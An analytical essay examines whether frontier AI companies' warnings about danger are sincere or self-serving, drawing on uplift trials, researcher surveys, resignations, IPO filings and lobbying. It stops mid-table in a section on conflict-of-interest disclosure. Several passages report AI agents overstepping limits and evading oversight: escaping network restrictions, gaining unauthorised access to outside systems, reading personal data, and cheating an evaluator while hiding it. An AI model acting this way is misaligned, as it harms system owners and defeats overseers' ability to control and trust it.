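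AI companies' uplift trials are also mostly on paper, and their results are mixed. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without AI. Anthropic later reported notable uplift from Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The change could be due to newer models, differences in trial design, or chance, since some of the company trials had only eight to ten participants.

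The most recent example is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. Before releasing its model Beam, the company had a small number of novices write a plan for reconstructing a virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Beam's users scored lower. Reflection cautioned that the sample was small and included an outlier, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. A trial this small can't establish that, and comparing two models with each other doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search. A company about to release a model gains from reassuring results, and Reflection's conclusion was more reassuring than its evidence justified.

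Companies rely on small paper trials partly because of their commercial schedules. A researcher who co-wrote the Active Site trial points out, in a piece for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable, and he proposes running a trial like it about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

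### Why the results change at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, much smaller bench trial. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on machines that did not have one. They called the trial a pilot and did not claim to have proved anything.

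Bench work also requires skills that are hard to put into words, which biologists call tacit knowledge. A novice has to tell whether cells look healthy and handle them without contamination. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the movements. Experienced scientists may have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. Google sells AI, so it had little reason to play down its usefulness.

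Benchmarks can hide this difficulty because their questions are tidier than real laboratory work. When OpenAI introduced a new test of laboratory skills in November 2026, it acknowledged in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that existing benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. Experts also write many benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

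In the computer study, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability. The same may be true of Active Site's novices, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. Participants in that trial who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which counts against the idea that the others just needed to use it more. Determined criminals might still learn to use the models better over many months.

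Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, looked at the models' mistakes in molecular cloning. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which is done on a computer, and then join them in the laboratory. The laboratory step was probably easier for novices than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, only 12 of the 56 AI users who had requested the right pieces succeeded (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of 29 is a success rate of 41%.

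If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and they had then done as well as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been more careful in the lab. The internet group requested correct materials at about the same rate as the AI users, so bad advice from AI cannot be the only reason people chose badly.

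SecureBio has a position to defend. It helped run the computer study, and *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), published on its site nine days before the reanalysis, argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse. Mak also worked on the reanalysis. Whatever the motives behind it, the recount exposes a real weakness in the original coding. It does not show that novices with 2026 models would finish all the core tasks, since most AI users also failed at virus production. Testing that would take another laboratory trial, and Reflection says its own trials are at an early stage.

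## What surveys and resignations show about belief and pay

If money from frontier AI companies causes alarm about AI, the people they pay should be more alarmed than comparable people they don't pay. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that this prediction fails. He says that experts with no ties to these companies are just as concerned, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that a plot to profit from such warnings would be "incredibly dumb".

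### What researchers outside the companies believe

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

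Grace has run nearly the same survey since 2016, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the 2023 round worked. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors and offered each $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid mainly attracting people who worry about AI. About 15% answered.

Each respondent got a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and one of three questions about the chance of extinction or disempowerment: at any time, within 100 years, or because humans could not control AI. The median answer was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, so the choice of question could determine whether a journalist writes "most researchers".

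Worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds that those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Even if this bias were large, many researchers would still be worried. If half of the respondents give at least a 10% chance of disaster, and non-respondents are half as likely to do so, about 29% of all the researchers contacted hold that view.

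The survey is much better evidence of what researchers believe than of how dangerous AI is. Grace warns that their forecasts are unreliable, and that many respondents may have had disasters short of extinction in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, later regretted taking part in an earlier round. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. In the 2023 round, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

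A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not their main concern. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%. The result is compatible with Grace's 2023 survey, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a one-in-ten chance. Misinformation was also the most common serious concern in Grace's survey.

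Testing the prediction, though, requires comparing researchers by employer. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%. This is strong evidence against the idea that only company employees believe in the danger. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because one group's median could be well above 5%, and "industry" includes many firms that don't build frontier models.

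Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, came closer to a direct comparison. They interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, including seven current employees of frontier companies, four former employees and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so at least four of the academics must have agreed. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive self-improvement than the company researchers were. This gives the charge some support, though only weak support, because only 25 of 182 people accepted the invitation and the team found many of them through papers on self-improvement or personal contacts.

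Academics may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to pay. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces their caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much.

Many people who aren't paid by AI companies want them to slow down. Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, in which 55% to 77% of US adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

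### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander argues that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies, and his first example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion, Amodei debates strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, when he was an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival laboratories would cooperate.

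The 2013 record is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell shares in 2026. The 2017 interview is weaker evidence, because an AI laboratory was already paying him. Neither shows whether he now describes the danger more strongly than he would if he had nothing to sell.

Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of a disagreement inside OpenAI. Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired in 2017, proposed ways for laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company would raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman did not see caution as a way to make money.

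The companies' warnings became more dire in 2026, shortly before their planned stock-market listings, but worrying new incidents had also occurred. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then checked about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

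Alexander's claim that the plot would be dumb is harder to test, since companies sometimes do dumb things. The reaction in September 2026 gives it some support. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Such a ban would stop the companies from building what they say they are close to building. But the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, so an executive who expected the White House to block harsh rules could have thought raising the alarm was fairly safe.

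### People who gave up the pay

Someone who resigns over a company's risks usually loses salary and sometimes shares, so the resignation is evidence that they believe the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander reports could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo then started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

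Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks he likely gave up millions of dollars in shares. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders have only his word for what was said in private, but if he is right, these executives are understating their fears in public, not lying to cause alarm as they have been accused of doing.

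Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, among the experts unaffiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked for Google until 2023, when he quit to warn the public, so his case is better evidence about resignations than about outsiders. Alexander also mentions Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so a stake in an AI company doesn't always produce alarm.

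People who give up a lot of money to issue a warning are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. Leaving can also bring them attention and a new career. The public record of resignations is skewed towards alarm, because employees who leave after deciding that the danger is exaggerated have less reason to say so publicly. A fair count would include everyone who left a company in a given period and their reasons for leaving.

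Some employees who stayed have given warnings just as severe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites an estimate of about 50%, with no timeframe, from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so they cannot show whether people who stay are more worried than people who leave.

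In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing alongside more than a thousand colleagues is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but the statement shows that concern extends well beyond a few chief executives.

### The suggestion that Coxon's exit was staged

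Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that David Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Elon Musk, who owns a rival frontier company, called it a "psy op".

Much of the evidence for this comes from Parker Thayer, a researcher whose findings Ough describes. Thayer found that people who fear extinction from AI had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, when sharing strongly affects how many others see them. He linked these people to funding networks that include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who help fund these networks, are also Anthropic investors. Thayer thought it suspicious that Coxon resigned so close to the introduction of a radical AI bill. One day after the resignation, Common Dreams reported a poll favourable to a bill from Sanders and another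 lawmaker.

Early support from people who already agreed with Coxon is weak evidence of a plot, because they would probably have shared news of a spontaneous resignation just as quickly. The poll's timing is slightly more suspicious, since somebody must have planned it before Coxon resigned, but it could easily be a coincidence. None of this shows that anyone paid Coxon or asked him to resign.

The funders' supposed motive is also confused. Thayer suspected a campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", but such regulation would destroy the value of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments in Anthropic. Coxon also attacked Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics who think the company wants regulation to keep out competitors can explain why it might welcome some alarm, but having a former employee call it irresponsible is a risky way to create that alarm.

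Researchers with other employers supported the warning. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Campaigners may have helped publicise Coxon's posts, but people also plan publicity for true warnings.

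### Worried people choose this work

People who already fear AI may choose to work for a company that promises to build it safely. Since its founding, Anthropic has presented itself as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Its staff could therefore be more worried than academics even if their pay doesn't affect what they believe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a self-selected group's answers can differ. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees answered a question adapted from Grace's 2023 survey. The table also includes a February 2026 survey of leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities.

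| Who answered | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | 40% to 60% | 50.5% |

The comparison is rough because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, the 2026 survey asked only about the period before 2100, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Still, the Harvard audience didn't need AI company salaries to give the highest estimates.

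Selection can also make a company's staff less worried. People who think building advanced AI is reckless may refuse to apply, or may leave as Kokotajlo did. A company where colleagues discuss extinction every day may also put off people who think such talk is nonsense. A staff survey would then miss both groups. Those who remain may sincerely agree with one another and still be biased, like the psychotherapy researchers whose allegiances predicted their results.

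Pay may matter more on questions that directly affect a company's costs. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics' views were closer to the public's. The gap is small, and selection could explain it too.

Some of the outside evidence also has the same funders as the people whose claims it supposedly corroborates. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please any funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The respondents, most of whom had no stake in the result, were free to answer 0%. The funders could more plausibly have influenced which questions were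 included, and van Erven's complaint was about the questions.

To separate the effect of pay from selection, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI risk before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave. They could also compare people who accepted a job offer with those who declined one. Amodei's 2013 discussion, in which he was already worried, is a rough version of this test for one person.

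## Who gained and who paid, from financial and political records

Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later it announced that the banks handling the sale had bought all the extra shares they were entitled to, which brought the company's own proceeds to about $91.6 billion before fees. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion and was the largest on record, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic had warned of catastrophe for much of the year, so the critics can point to a very large reward. But its revenue had also grown by about 45% in the third quarter alone, and investors might have paid as much for that growth without any warnings.

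### Warnings and funding rounds

Critics often point to the timing of companies' warnings. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight around the start of June when both companies published warnings, released new flagship models and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. The table shows the time between each of Anthropic's best-known warnings of 2025 and 2026 and the company's next funding round or public step towards a listing.

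| Warning | Date | Next funding event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | $13 billion round, 2 September 2025 | 103 days |
| Blackmail study | 20 June 2025 | The same round | 74 days |
| Report on AI-assisted extortion | 27 August 2025 | The same round | 6 days |
| Spying campaign | 13 November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia deal, 18 November 2025 | 5 days |
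| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | $65 billion round, 28 May 2026 | 51 days |
| Paper on AI that builds itself | Early June 2026 | Public listing papers, 26 October 2026 | About 145 days |
| Attack on HAWK | 28 July 2026 | The same papers | 90 days |
| Chief executive's essay on slowing down | About 10 September 2026 | The same papers | About 45 days |

Four of the eight warnings came within 60 days before a funding event, which is about what chance would produce. Anthropic also announced rounds in March 2025 and February 2026, and it submitted its confidential draft on 1 June 2026. With the final pricing in November, there were eight funding events in 23 months, and the 60-day periods before them cover 55% of the days from January 2025 to November 2026. If the eight warnings had been issued on random dates, about four would have fallen in those periods. The June paper came out in the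 same week as the confidential draft, so a critic could fairly raise the count to five, which is still close to chance.

Someone who chose different warnings would get a different count, and a company could still have timed one of them deliberately. The shortest gaps between a warning and a deal aren't the strongest evidence of that, because investors negotiate large private deals for weeks. Anthropic announced the spying campaign five days before the Microsoft and Nvidia deal, and the two investors had probably settled most of their terms by then. Anthropic also didn't choose when the September alarm began. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces it to Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September, before the chief executive's essay. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that a colleague's warning that week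 could complicate the listing.

### How investors react to danger

Researchers could test the advertising charge more directly with an event study, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes for data breaches. In an event study, researchers collect dated announcements, estimate how a company's shares normally move, and check whether the shares moved unusually in the day or so around each announcement. No published event study appears to cover warnings about AI danger.

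The closest studies address different questions. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models and found that shares that tend to move with AI news did better than others around those dates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) looked at bond prices around model releases. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by type of AI risk and tested whether investors earned more on shares that were sensitive to each type. News classed under misinformation risk had a reliable link with returns, though peaks in this news mostly reflected stories about AI policy. No other type had a reliable link, including malicious use. The articles yielded no usable measure for failures of AI systems' own safety, the danger that company leaders talk about most.

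Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether AI companies gain from danger claims. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that shares in many software and security companies fell sharply in the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Investors evidently took a warning about hacking as news of a powerful competitor, as the advertising charge assumes. But Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026) describes a sell-off in the same industry two months earlier, caused by ordinary office plug-ins for Claude, so Anthropic could frighten its competitors' shareholders without mentioning danger. On 3 December Anthropic's own shares reached $123.18, 48% above the listing price, while investors were weighing news about threats to encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity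 Stocks Rise* (2026) notes that US agencies had also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, so the rise could equally be a response to reassurance.

A useful study would have to separate danger from capability, because most warnings report both. Researchers could compare three kinds of announcement: a model can do something harmful, a model misbehaved without showing any new skill, and a model gained a skill with no warning attached. If alarm itself attracts money, share prices should rise more after the first kind than after the third. They would need to choose the announcements by a fixed rule before looking at prices, exclude days with other important news, and run the same test on random dates.

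Such a study would also need many more warnings than researchers can use yet, because Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November and OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. If the shares typically move by 4% a day for unrelated reasons, researchers with ten warnings could reliably detect only an average effect of about 3.5% or more, which for a company worth $1.5 trillion is more than $50 billion. With 50 warnings, they could detect an effect of about 1.6%. They would still learn nothing about the private investors who funded Anthropic before it listed.

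### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company can warn of disaster in an interview at little legal risk. The news site The State of AI argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that Anthropic's stock market listing would change this. Under US law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration document, generally without proving intent to deceive. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the document and the underwriting banks.

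Anthropic warned in its public filing of 26 October that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with great autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledged this concern within its own organisation. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

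The legal threat makes these warnings less informative than they seem. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company left out, but have little to sue over if it listed a danger that never materialised, so a cautious lawyer will include remote ones. Much of the text also concerns ordinary business trouble, such as computing contracts. The filing's statements about past events are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed outside systems without authorisation during security tests, and that one model had used a password it found to become an administrator and had read someone's personal information. A false account of those events would expose the company to lawsuits, and the owners of the systems could contradict it.

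Anthropic's public statements were more specific than its filing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The accounts of the filing mention no such probability or date. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who thinks AI is very dangerous, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

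Securities law could explain part of the gap between the calmer filing and the interviews. Companies normally get some legal protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but not when they first sell shares to the public, so a lawyer would strike out a dated prediction whether or not Amodei believed it. A sceptic could still argue that the filing is the honest version and the interviews are exaggerated, but the two do not contradict each other on whether the danger exists.

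Anthropic could have made more of extinction risk in its IPO filing if it thought that fear of extinction sold shares. The founders did come close to using danger as advertising in their letter to investors, where they wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the opposite complaint, that the company wrote little about risks to everyone else. That focus reflects the form more than it reflects Anthropic, because risk factors exist to inform investors.

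### When companies do exaggerate to raise money

US regulators have punished companies for "AI washing", which means exaggerating what their AI does, or claiming to use AI when they don't, to attract customers or investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and the true automation rate was effectively zero.

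These cases show that some founders will overstate capability to raise money, but not that investors fund companies for claiming their products are dangerous, since all three companies had advertised usefulness. The claims were also ones that an insider or a regulator could easily disprove. The comparable accusation against a frontier company would be that its model cannot do what a danger report describes, but outside testers have mostly confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview can build attacks.

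### The case for regulatory capture

A company may sincerely fear its product and still propose the remedy that suits it best, so the capture argument does not require the warnings to be false. David Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026 but chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the capture argument in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, and to stop asking for favours in return. He objected to their request for an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and to an official approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes a company pay for harm its product causes. He also questioned the independence of METR, the non-profit that tests their models.

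Approval rules, protection from lawsuits and an agreement among competitors to slow down would each be worth a lot to an established company. Approval costs roughly the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million, so it is a heavier burden on the smaller firm. If approval also shields a company from lawsuits, the company gains protection that a rival without approval can't get. Competitors who agree to slow down together can save money on computing without losing customers to one another. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) adds a financial motive, arguing that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900 billion on computing. Suspicion of the companies' motives extends beyond the political right.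 Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The companies' positions on actual laws only partly fit this argument. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a scale far beyond most start-ups, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic and its largest rivals exceed both thresholds. A company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to choose a law that exempts small ones, although the law could still burden a challenger that grew quickly.

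OpenAI has moved away from the strict rules that would best protect it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Calls for independent testing returned in 2026, but a company that consistently sought protection through licensing would not have argued against it in 2025.

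Anthropic's draft bill is the best test, because the company wrote it for private circulation. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded to The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the main bill in some respects and weaker in others. Given how much state law it would have displaced, Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing.

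A company that wanted licences to keep out rivals would not have drafted a bill that makes the government go to court to stop a release. The draft counts against the version of capture that Sacks describes. It gives some support to a milder version, in which a company uses public alarm to gain influence over policy, then writes lenient national rules that replace stricter local ones. Those rules would benefit Anthropic's rivals just as much, including those that never issued warnings.

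The antitrust request is harder to judge. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A cartel would insist on that condition, but so would a company that believed a careless rival would overtake it. The exemption's terms would help distinguish the two. If it covered only the sharing of safety findings and test results, it would do little to help companies fix prices. If it let them limit how much computing they sold, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

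### What alarm has cost

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview cost Anthropic money. The company gave up general sales of its best model, offered partners free use that it valued at $100 million, and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million because the company calculated that figure from its own prices. Seven weeks later, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, so the restriction apparently did no lasting financial damage.

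The evidence of gain is stronger for the partners than for Anthropic. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 partners, all large American organisations, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules exclude from access. The partners' disclosures of software flaws more than doubled relative to those of the excluded firms, and the partners fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for finding flaws, lost some of their market. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved to other companies' products.

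Mosk also found that the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. The share fell because the partners disclosed 2.8 times as many flaws while the number exploited did not change. The finding shows that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it is weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. The comparison also depends on firms in countries with different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

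Alarm can also lead a government to act against the company that raised it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, which covers national security law, described the government's wider practice as licensing in all but name, and noted that OpenAI had at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, estimated from its third-quarter revenue and growth rate, so losing every sale for 19 days would have cost it roughly $2.4 billion. The real loss was surely smaller, because customers could still use older models. But some customers may also have decided that it is risky to rely on a supplier whose models can be withdrawn suddenly.

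The order weighs against the idea that raising alarm was a safe way to win favourable rules. Anthropic had described its models as unusually dangerous, and it was the first company to be severely restricted. A critic might reply that Anthropic misjudged the government, or that it expected to benefit later, when newcomers would face the same controls. Either could be true, but both make the supposed plan riskier and the reward more distant.

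OpenAI also gave up a release when it scrapped GPT-6.1 over safety. The blogger Reece (2026) called the decision "a good sign", though he thinks the risk to humanity is zero. The cost depends on how good the model was and how soon a replacement was ready, and outsiders can't judge either from the announcement.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public loss came instead from its refusal to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The company objected that this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for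 its speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute shows that Anthropic will accept a serious loss to keep limits on how customers use its models. Defenders sometimes also cite it as proof that the company's warnings are sincere, but it is weak evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerates test results. The limits would make sense even if its models were no more capable than anyone else's, and the government did not punish Anthropic for saying that Claude was dangerous.

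### Reasons to play danger down

Several AI companies have been slow to publish frightening results about their models, although companies that profited from alarm should be eager to publish them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document more than a month later. All three companies may simply have been in a hurry, but that would still mean they cared more about selling the models than about warning people of them.

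In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Investors can now expect Anthropic to keep building when its warnings conflict with its competitive position, so the company risks less by issuing them than it did before. The decision does not mean that Anthropic thinks the danger has shrunk.

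Political spending is the clearest record of what people in the industry want from government, because it costs them money. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side of the issue. Anthropic's donation is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish for rules it finds acceptable. Brockman's contribution is very hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten the public into regulating AI, since he was paying to elect politicians who would resist regulation.

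## How well disclosure, registration and independent auditors work

Financial records can show who stands to gain from a danger claim, but they don't stop anyone from slanting the evidence. Other fields have tried three safeguards: authors declare conflicts of interest, researchers register their plans before they have results, and regulators change who chooses and pays the auditor. Disclosure is the cheapest of the three and has the weakest record.

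### Disclosure can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Students called estimators saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Other students, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest to only some estimators.

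Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
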